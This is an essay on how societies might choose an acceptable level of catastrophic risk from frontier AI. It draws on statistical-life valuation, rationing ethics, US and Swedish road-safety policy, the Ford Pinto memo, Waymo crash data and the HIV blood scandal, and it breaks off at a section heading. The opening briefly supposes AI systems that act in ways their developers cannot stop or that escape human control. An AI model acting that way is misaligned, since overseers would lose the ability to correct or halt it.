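# How societies should choose an acceptable level of catastrophic risk from frontier AI

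## What it means to choose an acceptable risk, and who can do the choosing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models carry some risk of catastrophe. A model might help a small group make a biological weapon, or it might attack the computers that run a power grid or act in ways its developers can no longer stop. Developers can lower the risk by testing a model for longer, filtering its answers, monitoring its use, guarding it against theft or withholding it. Each of these measures takes money or time, usually both, and no safeguard eliminates the risk from a working model.

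A limit on risk exists whether or not anyone announces it. A company that tests a model for three weeks when it could have tested for three months has accepted the risk of missing whatever longer testing might have uncovered. A government that passes no law has accepted the limits that companies choose. A limit can be too strict as well as too loose, because a model that is held back brings no medical discoveries or cheaper services.

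Democracies have made decisions like this before. They allow road traffic that kills people every year, transfuse blood that might carry disease, ration donated organs, draft soldiers, and license reactors and airliners. In each case somebody decided, openly or not, how much harm to allow. Some of those arrangements lasted, while others broke down.

### Risk, and what is left of it

Risk has two parts, the likelihood of a harm and its severity. A plant with a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people has the same expected toll as an activity that kills exactly ten people every year. Many people would not treat the two alike, so a limit on risk (a risk threshold) has to give both likelihood and severity, not just their product.

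Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. If a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts to get weapons advice out of a model, the residual risk comes from the one that gets through and from any way around the filter that its designers didn't anticipate.

Acceptable risk is a level of residual risk that a decision-maker with authority permits. People need not like it or think it negligible. The words "with authority" matter here. An AI company can decide what risk it will run, but whether it has the standing to accept that risk for people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders is a separate question, and much of the argument about AI limits turns on it. (Companies have mostly avoided stating a level of risk at all, and have written their limits as capability thresholds, AI abilities that trigger extra safeguards.)

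### Lives nobody can name

Most decisions about risk concern people whom nobody can identify in advance. In a 1968 essay, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished identified lives from statistical ones. A miner trapped underground is an identified life. A statistical life is one expected death spread over many people. If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, one death is expected, but nobody knows whose it will be.

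*Pricelessness and Life* (Keating, 2005) quotes an example from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The builders of the Mont Blanc road tunnel knew that about one man would die for each kilometre they dug, but they went ahead to shorten the journey from Rome to Paris. If the names of the dead had been known beforehand, the project would have been unthinkable. Calabresi also worried that societies spend millions to rescue a few identified people when the same money would save many more if spent on general safety.

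To compare such deaths with costs, government agencies use the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much money people pay or accept for small changes in their own risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. A rule that prevents 20 expected deaths a year is then worth $200 million a year. An agency that considers only costs and benefits would adopt the rule if it cost $150 million a year and reject it if it cost $250 million.

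The $10 million figure is not the price of a person, since hardly anyone would agree to die for that sum. The $100 answer is weak evidence of what the same people would pay to escape a 1-in-10 risk. The figure also depends on wealth, because richer people can pay more for safety.

Health systems more often count in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year of life in full health or its equivalent, so a treatment that gives a patient four more years at half of full health yields two QALYs. If the treatment costs $60,000, the health system pays $30,000 per QALY and can compare that with other uses of the money. The two measures can favor different policies, because an agency that uses a single value of a statistical life counts the deaths of a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old equally, while a count of QALYs gives far more weight to the first. Critics object that QALYs undervalue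 extra years of life for disabled people, because those years are scored lower to begin with.

Neither measure settles how strict a limit should be. Keating accepts Calabresi's point that societies must trade safety against other goods, but denies that they must do so as a market would. If any good can be traded for any other, enough convenience for enough people can outweigh a few deaths. Keating finds two stricter standards in American safety law. One requires reducing significant risks until the activity counts as "safe". The other requires as much precaution as is "feasible", up to the point where more would threaten the industry's long-run survival. Both rest on the idea that it is unfair to expose anyone to a significant danger of death for the sake of trivial gains to others.

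Keating admits a difficulty with the feasibility standard, which assumes that the industry is worth having because it thrives in the market. Applied to AI, the standard would require developers to take every precaution they could afford, but unlike a safety standard, it could never require the industry to stop.

Legal risk also tends to keep such calculations private. Keating cites the conventional wisdom among product-liability lawyers that a manufacturer should almost never tell a jury it kept a dangerous design because a safer one cost too much, since it will probably lose and may have to pay punitive damages. An AI company that published how many expected deaths it would accept to avoid months of delay would give its opponents in court the same kind of evidence.

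### Tragic choices

Calabresi returned to this conflict in *Tragic Choices* (1978), written with the constitutional lawyer Philip Bobbitt. The book studies decisions about life and death in which every method of deciding violates some value the society holds. Keating quotes their warning that, for a society built on the belief that no sum can equal a life, "a refusal to save lives is horribly costly". On this view, the millions spent on the trapped miner also help preserve a belief that people want to keep, so the spending is not simply a mistake in arithmetic.

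Calabresi and Bobbitt separate two decisions. The first-order decision is how much of a scarce good to provide, or how much of a harm to allow. The second-order decision is who receives the good or bears the harm. If a hospital budget pays for ten dialysis places and forty patients need one, the first-order decision is to fund ten places, and the second-order decision is which ten patients get them. The second decision gets the attention because it involves identifiable people. By the time the doctors meet the forty patients, the limit of ten seems fixed, even though someone chose it when drawing up the budget.

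According to Kirkus Reviews, the book examines several ways a society can make these decisions: free or manipulated markets, responsible political bodies, lotteries, and tradition or custom. None of them proves tenable alone, and societies end up mixing them and cycling from one to another.

A market would give the dialysis places to the highest bidders. It needs no committee, and the money could buy more machines. But it lets wealth decide who lives, and it puts an open price on something that people hold to be priceless. According to a Cato Institute review, Calabresi later called part of this damage "moral costs", meaning the pain people feel when a market allocates certain goods while wealth is unevenly distributed. A manipulated market is meant to reduce this pain through taxes and subsidies, for instance by charging the rich more for the same thing. This reduces the inequality, but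 the treatment still has an open price.

A legislature, or a committee that answers to one, can correct for differences in wealth, but it has to give reasons for its choices. If it explains why one patient should live and another should not, it ranks the worth of citizens whom the law calls equal, and if it doesn't explain, its choice looks arbitrary. On the first-order decision, it must declare in public how many deaths it will allow, and few politicians want to be on record with that number.

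Lotteries avoid ranking people because everyone in the draw has the same chance, but they ignore differences that people care about, such as who is sicker or who would benefit more. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that a scarce treatment should typically go straight to the people with the strongest claims. Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025), in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources*, defend lotteries only where the reasons do not settle who should get the resource. The two positions differ mostly over how often that happens.

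Even so, people dislike lotteries. *Tragic Random Choices* describes a survey in which the economist Paul Anand asked members of the public about a doctor who proposes to toss a coin to decide which of two patients gets the only available treatment. Most respondents called it very unfair. *Tragic Random Choices* objects that Anand gave them no alternative to compare it with, so the result shows more clearly that they dislike coin tosses than that they prefer any other method. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) explains the dislike by arguing that drawing lots means admitting that the reasons have run out, which people hate to do: "we prefer the rituals of reason." An open draw also shows everyone that there is not enough to go round, as Calabresi and Bobbitt noted, and officials may prefer that nobody dwell on it. Even with a lottery, someone still has to decide to hold it and choose who enters.

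Custom leaves the choice to habit and professional discretion, with no stated rule. *Tragic Random Choices* describes a doctor who cannot tell two patients apart on medical grounds, picks one at random in private, and presents the choice as a clinical judgement. Both patients may accept the decision because they think it rests on expertise. Custom sacrifices honesty, and with it the chance to check for prejudice. If the patients find out, they will trust the next doctor less.

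### The expert agency

Modern states also rely heavily on expert agencies, to which legislatures delegate decisions. Sunstein (2023) explains the appeal in *Second-Order Decisions*, whose title refers to decisions about how to decide, a different sense from Calabresi and Bobbitt's. Delegation takes legislators little effort up front and leaves the hard thinking to someone else. It also lets them escape blame for necessary but unpopular choices, which is one common argument for independent central banks.

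In 1993 Stephen Breyer, later a US Supreme Court justice, made a stronger case for leaving these decisions to agencies rather than juries. *Risk, Everyday Intuitions, and the Institutional Value of Tort Law* (Persad, 2010) sets out his argument that an agency can compare risks and spend effort where it saves the most lives. Juries cannot, because each sees one injured person rather than statistical lives, and different juries reach different answers. Breyer also thought that when the public and experts disagree about a danger, the public usually has the facts wrong.

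Persad replies that experts and the public often disagree about values. People commonly judge a newly created risk to be worse than an old one of equal size. Sunstein treats this as a bias against losses, but Persad argues that it can express a moral distinction between harming someone and failing to protect them, a question on which a toxicologist has no more authority than a juror. Persad concedes that some public fears rest on factual mistakes, and that the moral distinction may carry less weight for governments, which are involved in nearly everything.

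The main point holds despite this concession. An agency may know better than anyone how likely a given accident is, but it needs permission from elsewhere to decide what likelihood is acceptable. For AI, expert authority is somewhat weaker even on the factual question, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate.

### What would make a limit legitimate

If every method offends someone, a decision needs a quality that gives the losers reason to accept it even when they disagree with the result. That quality is legitimacy. The most widely used test for it comes from health rationing, where the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked when patients should accept a refusal of treatment. They set four conditions:

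- **Publicity.** The decision-maker publishes the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance.** The reasons are ones that fair-minded people, looking for terms that all can justify to each other, would accept as bearing on the matter.
- **Appeal.** People can challenge the decision, and the decision-maker revises it when new evidence or arguments warrant.
- **Enforcement.** Some form of regulation ensures that the decision-maker meets the other three conditions.

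The second condition attracts the most criticism, because people disagree about which reasons are relevant. In *Who decides who goes first?*, Battisti and Mannelli (2025) propose a minimum standard, which is that reasons should be impartial, free of logical error, open about their assumptions and consistent with the evidence. Even this standard helps distinguish between arguments against delaying AI. Outsiders could weigh and dispute the claim that delay would hand the lead to a less careful developer, but a developer's claim that delay would cost it market share gives the people exposed to the risk no reason to accept that risk.

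Battisti and Mannelli then ask who should write the rules for rationing care. They reject leaving it to individual doctors, whose private values nobody can inspect and who may treat similar cases differently. A team of doctors lacks the expertise to justify a choice between values. A wider team that includes ethicists can supply the arguments, but good arguments may support several incompatible rules. So they give the decision to an elected representative advised by experts. Although they are writing about which patient goes first, a second-order decision, their argument depends only on lasting disagreement about values. People disagree at least as much about how much catastrophic risk to run.

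The four conditions don't require that the people exposed to the risk have a say. A company could publish a limit with excellent reasons, hear appeals and submit to an auditor without asking anyone outside the company what the limit should be. Having a say can range from personal consent, to voting for the legislators who decide, to a consultation that officials are free to ignore. A fair procedure that meets all five requirements can still produce a bad limit.

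### When the risk falls on everyone

Much of the difficulty in Calabresi and Bobbitt's cases lies in the second-order decision, choosing between people. That decision would largely disappear with an engineered pandemic or an AI system beyond human control, because no committee could exempt anyone from the danger and no one could be confident of buying a way out.

Some problems of fair distribution remain, because countries with weak hospitals would suffer more in a pandemic, and the profits from AI go to far fewer people than the risk does. But lotteries and markets are less useful here than usual. There are no places to allocate by lottery, though a lottery can still select the citizens who deliberate. We cannot infer how much safety people want from what they buy, as we can when they pay more for a safer car, because nobody can buy a smaller share of the risk for themselves.

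That leaves the first-order decision of how likely a catastrophe of a given size should be allowed to be. In the hospital, the first-order decision looked like a fact of nature. Passengers can decline to fly, but nobody can decline the risk of an AI catastrophe, so it is much harder to excuse a decision-maker who never asked the people exposed to it.

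## Cars: how a yearly death toll came to be accepted

Calabresi used to present a hypothetical bargain to his first-year students of tort law, which covers compensation for injuries. Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* reprints the passage from a 1985 book of his. An evil deity offers the country a gift that would make life more pleasant, and in return asks for the lives of 1,000 young men and women a year, who will be picked at random and die horribly. The question shocks the students, and almost all of them refuse. Calabresi then asks how the gift differs from the automobile, which at the time killed some 55,000 Americans a year. He first stipulates that the gift cannot be one that saves lives, but he later drops that condition, so it doesn't help much to reply that ambulances are cars too.

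### Why the car seems different

Some drivers do choose the risk, as many people would point out, but others die because of choices that somebody else made. Nader's *The American Automobile Designed for Death?* (1958) describes how Robert Burelson was driving his wife and three small children home from a vacation when another car veered across the road into his path. All seven people in the two cars died. Pedestrians accept even less of the danger than passengers do, and their deaths rose from 4,302 in 2010 to an estimated 7,345 in 2022, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle standards. Cyclist deaths reached a 40-year high in 2025, according to Carscoops' *US Road Deaths Are Nearing A Record Low* (2026). Someone who lives far from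 work in a town without buses can avoid driving only by giving up the job.

Another answer is that nobody plans the deaths. The deity kills on purpose, whereas a crash is a side effect that almost everyone involved would have avoided if they could. That difference matters a great deal when a court judges a driver, but less when a government judges its own policy. The government knows roughly how many people will die next year, much as the builders of the Mont Blanc tunnel knew roughly how many workers would die. Even in 2025, a good year, the US total fell by less than 7 percent from 2024.

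A better answer is that people can reduce the number of deaths from cars, while the number that Calabresi's deity demands is fixed. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths in 2025 at 36,640, down from 39,254 in 2024 and well below the figure Calabresi used. The rate per 100 million vehicle miles was above five in the mid-1960s. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts it at 1.10 in 2025. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, though nearly all of the improvement came in the first quarter, and deaths in the second quarter fell by only 0.2 percent.

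Anyone who relies on this answer accepts the toll only as long as the country is doing what it reasonably can to reduce deaths, so somebody has to decide what is reasonable.

### A total that nobody set

The deity names the number of deaths in advance, but no legislature, agency or court has ever decided that 36,640 road deaths a year is acceptable, or that 55,000 was. In Calabresi and Bobbitt's terms, the first-order decision exists only as the sum of smaller decisions, many of them about other things.

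Congress voted twice to loosen the national speed limit without having to state how many deaths a higher limit was worth. It had set the limit at 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel during an oil embargo. Road deaths fell from about 54,000 in 1973 to about 45,000 the next year, partly because people drove more slowly and partly because they drove less. Congress let states raise the limit on rural interstates in 1987 and gave them back full control in 1995.

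Drink-driving law came late. When more than 50,000 people a year were dying on US roads, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the only surprise about drunk driving becoming an important issue was that it had taken so long. Safety organizations blamed drunk drivers for half of the deaths, which the reviewer thought exaggerated. In 1984 Congress threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, and by 2004 every state had set its blood alcohol limit for drivers at 0.08 percent. Utah lowered its limit to 0.05 percent in 2018, and states that stay at 0.08 allow whatever deaths the lower limit would have prevented.

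Courts and car buyers also influence how many road deaths a society accepts. When an injured person sues, a jury sets damages, insurance premiums change, and the manufacturer either changes the design or pays. In the late 1960s, Vickrey's *Automobile Accidents, Tort Law, Externalities, and Insurance* put the material cost of US crashes at $8 billion to $12 billion a year, about as much as the country spent on providing the roads, and remarked on how little attention economists had given to who should bear it. The Cato Institute review quotes Calabresi's view that tort law does price lives, but in ways that avoid the moral costs of doing so "obviously and directly". Buyers affect the death toll when they choose a heavy pickup, which protects the people inside it but is more dangerous to anyone it hits.

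The arrangement has lasted for about a century, probably in part because nobody has to defend the total number of deaths. Reformers can work on one cause at a time. A parent whose child was killed by a drunk driver can campaign for a lower alcohol limit without campaigning against cars. The drawback is that nobody is responsible for the total, and a legislator who would never vote for 36,640 deaths can vote for each of the measures that together produce them.

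### One rule, step by step

The US Department of Transportation assigns a dollar value to each death when it evaluates a regulation or an investment, and it uses that value in its analysis of vehicle standards. A 1966 law requires these standards to be practicable, meet the need for safety and be stated in objective terms. The department publicly conducted each stage of its 2024 rulemaking on automatic emergency braking, which makes a car brake by itself when its sensors detect an imminent collision.

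In 2016, 20 manufacturers with more than 99 percent of the US market voluntarily agreed to fit low-speed automatic braking to nearly all new cars by September 2022, and about 90 percent of vehicles built that year had it. But the agreement covered only low speeds, and most deaths happen above 25 miles per hour. NHTSA also doubted that the market would deliver automatic braking for pedestrians as quickly as braking for other cars, because pedestrian braking protects someone other than the buyer.

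Congress ordered a binding rule in November 2021. NHTSA proposed one in June 2023, received more than 1,000 comments, and issued the final version in May 2024. The agency's sums ran as follows:

- **Benefits.** The rule would prevent at least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries a year. The agency converts injuries into fractions of a death, discounts future benefits at 3 or 7 percent a year, and multiplies by $11.6 million, the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life in 2020 dollars. The total is $6.2 billion to $7.6 billion.
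- **Costs.** Better software for every new vehicle costs $282 million a year, and an extra radar sensor for the 5 percent that need one costs $72 million, or $354 million in all.
- **Result.** Each equivalent life saved costs $550,000 to $680,000, a small fraction of the $11.6 million that the department considers worth spending.

The US Department of Transportation's first value of a statistical life, in 1993, was $2.5 million, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). The value was $9.1 million by 2012 and is now $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated in March 2026). At that value, the 362 deaths alone would count for about $5.1 billion a year before discounting.

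The figure made little difference in this case, though, because the rule would have passed the test at seventeen times the cost and Congress had already ordered it. The dispute was over practicability, meaning how soon carmakers could comply. The 2023 proposal gave them three years for most of the requirements, and the final rule gave them until September 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), the carmakers' trade group, still challenged the rule in court. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move the deadline to September 2031, because tests of 2025 models showed that current systems still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light.

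Based on the agency's 2024 estimate, delaying the brake requirement by two years could lead to as many as 720 more deaths. The number would be lower if carmakers comply early, or if the technology cannot yet do what the estimate assumed. The announcement does not include an estimate of these deaths. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and "particularly confounding" because the same department is hurrying driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, onto the road.

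### Ford does the same arithmetic

A similar calculation did lasting damage to Ford. In 1972 a Ford Pinto, a cheap small car, stalled on a California freeway, and another car hit it from behind. The Pinto's fuel tank ruptured and the car burned. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. In 1977 the magazine *Mother Jones* published "Pinto Madness", in which the journalist Mark Dowie estimated that at least 500 people had burned to death in Pintos and described a Ford memo that weighed burn deaths against the cost of preventing them. The next year a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

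Two Ford engineers wrote the memo in 1973, and the company sent it to NHTSA to argue against a proposed standard. It concerned fuel leaks when vehicles roll over, and it covered all 12.5 million cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, whoever made them. Most people who know the story wrongly believe that it was Ford's calculation about whether to fix the Pinto. The engineers counted deaths as a cost to society and did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. They used NHTSA's own value per life, which the agency had calculated mainly from lost earnings, with $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering.

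| | Ford memo, 1973 | Braking rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | 362 |
| Value per death | $200,000 | $11.6 million |
| Total benefit, with injuries | $49.5 million | $6.2–7.6 billion |
| Total cost | $137 million | $354 million |

The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected the popular version in a 1991 article, "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case". The jury never saw the memo, because the judge had kept it out of evidence. NHTSA had counted 27 deaths in fires after rear-end collisions, a small fraction of Dowie's estimate. The Pinto's overall safety record was about the same as that of other small cars, though it did worse in that kind of crash. But Schwartz accepted what the jurors had heard about crash tests exposing the tank's weakness and managers passing over cheap improvements to save money.

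Ford's result depended heavily on valuing each death at $200,000. Today's value of $14.2 million is worth roughly $2 million in 1973 prices. Halving that to allow for lower incomes at the time puts the 180 deaths alone at $180 million, which is more than the cost of the fix. With this value, Ford's method would have supported the standard that the company opposed.

The public was also angry that Ford stood to save money by skipping a fix while other people would have suffered the burns. A regulator, by contrast, gains nothing from leaving a defect alone, and it has to publish its reasoning and take comments before it acts. Officials still have reason to be tactful. The Cato Institute review quotes Calabresi as saying that people don't want government to tell them "too obviously" that some lives aren't worth saving, and the Department of Transportation's figure appears in guidance documents,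 which few drivers will ever see.

### Sweden names zero

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, the long-term goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. The policy assumes that people will always make mistakes, and it makes the designers of roads and vehicles responsible for keeping those mistakes from killing anyone. Speed limits are therefore based on what a human body can survive: about 30 kilometres per hour where cars meet pedestrians, 50 where they may hit each other from the side, and 70 where they may collide head-on. Where traffic goes faster, engineers separate it. Many Swedish country roads now have three lanes with a cable barrier between the two directions, and deaths on the converted roads fell by roughly three-quarters.

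Sweden had 541 road deaths in 1997. It aimed to halve them by 2007 but still had 471 that year. It then set a ceiling of 220 for 2020 and had 204, helped by light traffic in the pandemic. Deaths rose to 229 in 2023, and the ceiling for 2030 is 133. In the United States, road deaths have fallen only from about 42,000 to 36,640 since 1997. Sweden now has about 2 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, and the United States has nearly 11. Vision Zero doesn't explain the whole difference, because Sweden's roads were already among the safest in the world when the policy began, and safer cars helped every country.

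The Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik objected in 1999 that pursuing zero deaths at any cost could raise deaths overall, by taking money from other things that keep people alive. Sweden has not gone that far in practice. Its drivers still travel at speeds that kill, and its interim ceilings on deaths better reflect what the country accepts for now than the goal of zero does. The US Department of Transportation also declared zero the only acceptable number of deaths in its 2022 road safety strategy, yet it continues to reject safety measures that cost too much per life saved. The two positions can coexist if zero is the long-term goal and the limit on cost per life saved determines which measures come next, but only the cost limit ever leads the department to reject a measure.

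### Britain sets a standard for machines

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without them. It does this without putting a price on a life or setting a total number of deaths. Ministers must first consult businesses, road users and safety groups, and must lay the principles before Parliament. The line of authority is much clearer than it has ever been for American road deaths, because an elected legislature chose the level of safety, in words that a voter can understand, and left the engineering to others.

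Matching a careful and competent driver is a stricter standard than beating the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. In the United States, drunk drivers are involved in about three in ten road deaths. The stricter standard is also harder to check, because crash statistics cover all drivers and no one counts the careful ones separately. The comparison is possible only because there is a century of records on human driving, and frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes.

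The best evidence so far on driverless cars concerns Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 percent (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's own figures, which cover 271 million miles, are more favorable. The company reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That implies about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,025 expected for human drivers. The gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en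 271 millions de miles*, 2026).

The comparison has weak points. According to *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026), crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. Empty taxis have nobody inside to hurt, which may explain some of the reduction in injuries, but would not explain why Waymo has fewer crashes of all kinds.

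Deaths are the hardest outcome to judge. At the average US rate, 271 million miles of driving would produce about three deaths, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would be only modest evidence about Waymo's death rate. Waymo would need to drive billions of miles to measure that rate with much precision.

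## Blood transfusion: from hidden expert judgement to near-zero risk

Unlike road deaths, which are publicly counted, the risk in a bag of blood is invisible to patients. Until the mid-1980s, experts decided largely out of public view how much of that risk was acceptable. When HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, entered the blood supply, thousands of patients died because of the experts' mistakes. Governments then began to accept almost no risk from blood, and they now spend far more to remove a tiny risk from it than they would to save the same number of lives on the roads.

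### How one donor reaches many patients

A virus in a donor's blood usually passes to whoever receives it. Blood services split most donations into red cells, platelets and plasma, and give each part to a different patient, so one infected donor can infect three people.

People with haemophilia faced much more danger. The most common form leaves them short of Factor 8, a protein that helps blood to clot, so they bleed into their joints and sometimes the brain. In the 1960s doctors began treating them with cryoprecipitate, a frozen product that local blood centres made from single donations. In the 1970s drug companies began selling Factor 8 as a freeze-dried powder, called concentrate, which patients could keep at home and inject themselves. The companies made it by pooling plasma from 1,000 to 20,000 or more donors, according to *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995), an Institute of Medicine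 study commissioned by the US government.

If a fraction *p* of donors carries a virus, the chance that a pool of *n* donations contains it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses an illustrative rate of one infected donor in 10,000.

| Donations in the pool | Chance that the pool contains the virus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 192 (Oxford, 1971) | 1.9% |
| 7,500 (Elstree, England's main plant, 1983) | 53% |
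| 20,000 (a large US pool) | 86% |

The British pool sizes come from the Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024). The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Brian Langstaff, rejected the argument that pool size hardly mattered because patients who needed constant treatment would eventually have been exposed to the virus. Many patients needed treatment only occasionally, and large pools helped a new and rare virus spread. One man in the south of England gave blood in March 1984 and learned that autumn that he had AIDS. All three people who received transfusions from him caught HIV. Doctors also gave a single batch of concentrate containing his plasma to 38 people with bleeding disorders, infecting some of them.

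### Titmuss and the price of blood

In 1970 the British social researcher Richard Titmuss published *The Gift Relationship*, which compared Britain's system of unpaid donation with the American one, where many people sold their blood. He argued that people who need the money have a reason to hide their illnesses, so bought blood is more dangerous. He also thought that payment discourages people from giving, and that a market moves blood from the poor to the rich.

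The evidence on hepatitis supported his first claim. Garrott Allen of Stanford University had warned since 1959 that paid donors were more likely to carry it, and in 1975 he told a British official that one commercial concentrate, made from the plasma of "Skid-row derelicts", gave hepatitis to 50 to 90 percent of its users. The United States switched to volunteers for whole blood in the 1970s, and hepatitis among patients fell. But blood banks also began testing for hepatitis B then, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the switch to volunteers.

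His second claim has held up less well. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow asked why offering money to some people should stop others from giving. In a 2008 Swedish experiment, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found that a payment of about $7 cut the share of women willing to become donors from 52 to 30 percent, but had no clear effect on men. The effect on women disappeared when they could give the money to charity. In 2013, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed field studies of real donations and found that nearly all rewards brought in more blood, with little sign that it was less safe. Most of those rewards were small, such as gift cards or a day off work, so the review is weaker evidence about people who sell plasma for income.

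AIDS exposed a weakness in the first claim too. In the late 1970s many gay men in American cities gave blood often, partly to help researchers develop a hepatitis B vaccine. Some of these generous volunteers carried a virus that nobody had yet identified. Scottish officials trusted their unpaid donors too much, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry, and a batch made from the blood of about 4,000 of them infected patients in Edinburgh. Companies still pay most American plasma donors, but they now treat the plasma to kill viruses, so the donor's honesty matters much less.

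### "One per million"

In July 1982 the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) reported three people with haemophilia who had AIDS. In December it reported a baby who had fallen ill after transfusions. At a meeting in Atlanta on January 4, 1983, CDC scientists proposed that blood banks ask male donors whether they had ever had sex with a man. They also wanted every donation tested for an antibody to hepatitis B that most AIDS patients had. This was a surrogate test, which looks for something associated with a disease when no test for the disease itself exists.

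Commercial plasma firms were the first to question donors about their sexual history. In December 1982, Alpha Therapeutics began turning away men who had sex with men, and its competitors followed within months. The Institute of Medicine suggests that the firms wanted to protect their customers, avoid lawsuits and look as safe as their rivals. The volunteer blood banks refused to ask because they thought the question would insult donors and cause shortages. Gay organizations called it discriminatory.

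The dispute over the surrogate test was about numbers that nobody had checked properly. The CDC predicted that the test would catch 90 percent of donors with AIDS, but never published the data behind that figure. Other studies suggested 25 to 40 percent. A well-designed study found 62 percent in 1985, when a test for HIV itself was becoming available. Blood banks using the surrogate test would have lost about 6 percent of their donors, nearly all of them healthy.

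In June 1983 the blood banks estimated the risk of catching AIDS at one per million patients transfused. About four million Americans received transfusions each year, so this implied about four infections a year. More than 12,000 recipients caught HIV before testing began. The Institute of Medicine concluded that officials had chosen a figure low enough to justify doing nothing more, and had kept to it all year as evidence against it grew.

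Stanford University's blood bank did not wait, and in July 1983 it began using a different surrogate test, which measured the balance of immune cells in donated blood. Over two years it screened 33,831 donations and discarded 586. When researchers later tested the stored samples, they found HIV in 11 of those 586, or about one in 3,000 of all the donations screened. Stanford is close to San Francisco, where AIDS was unusually common, but the gap between one in 3,000 and one in a million is too large for geography alone to explain.

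In December 1983 an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates blood, considered the hepatitis test again. Industry members proposed a task force to study it. An internal memo at Cutter Biological, a manufacturer, called the task force "a delaying tactic". A year earlier, the committee's chairman, Joseph Bove, had said in public that there was too little evidence to restrict donations from gay men. Within weeks of that statement, he wrote to fellow blood bankers that he had "little doubt" more transfusion cases would appear.

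The Institute of Medicine found that officials repeatedly took "the least aggressive option that was justifiable". They were weighing costs against benefits, mostly without saying so and many of them probably without realizing it. Blood banks, manufacturers and gay organizations argued their case in the discussions, but no one represented the people who would need a transfusion the next year.

### Britain reassures its patients

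On May 9, 1983, Spence Galbraith, who ran the centre that tracked infectious disease in Britain, advised the health department to withdraw all products made from American blood donated after 1978. An official there, Diana Walford, called this premature because patients would lose a major source of Factor 8. The department did not pass the advice to ministers or to the committee on the safety of blood products, which met in July and let imports continue. The committee agreed to keep its decision under review, but the Infected Blood Inquiry found no sign that it did.

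The department treated the matter as a choice between imported concentrate and no treatment. But every regional blood director from those years who gave evidence to Langstaff said his centre could quickly have made more cryoprecipitate, which nobody had asked the centres to do. Langstaff thought imports should have stopped, and that doctors should have saved British concentrate for emergencies and planned surgery and used cryoprecipitate for most other bleeds.

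Ministers told the public that there was "no conclusive proof" that blood products transmitted AIDS. Their officials' briefing had added that the evidence suggested transmission was likely, but ministers left this out of their letters and speeches. Arthur Bloom, the country's most influential haemophilia doctor, advised patients in May 1983 to stay on concentrate. Two weeks later, his own hospital in Cardiff issued guidelines that steered children and people with mild haemophilia away from imported products.

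By February 1983, doctors at Treloar's, a boarding school with its own haemophilia centre, were examining boys for signs of AIDS without telling them why. Only about 30 of the 122 pupils with haemophilia who attended between 1970 and 1987 are still alive.

Money and clinical habit had shaped the supply for years before that. The government promised in 1975 to make Britain self-sufficient in Factor 8 but did not approve a proper factory until 1982. At the end of that year, when an American company was about to offer a heat-treated concentrate, one official worried that doctors would demand it at great cost, and that heating would waste so much Factor 8 that "Goodness knows what size factory we'd need!" Scotland issued only heated Factor 8 from December 1984. England followed in May 1985 but did not recall its unheated stock.

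### France and Canada use up their stock
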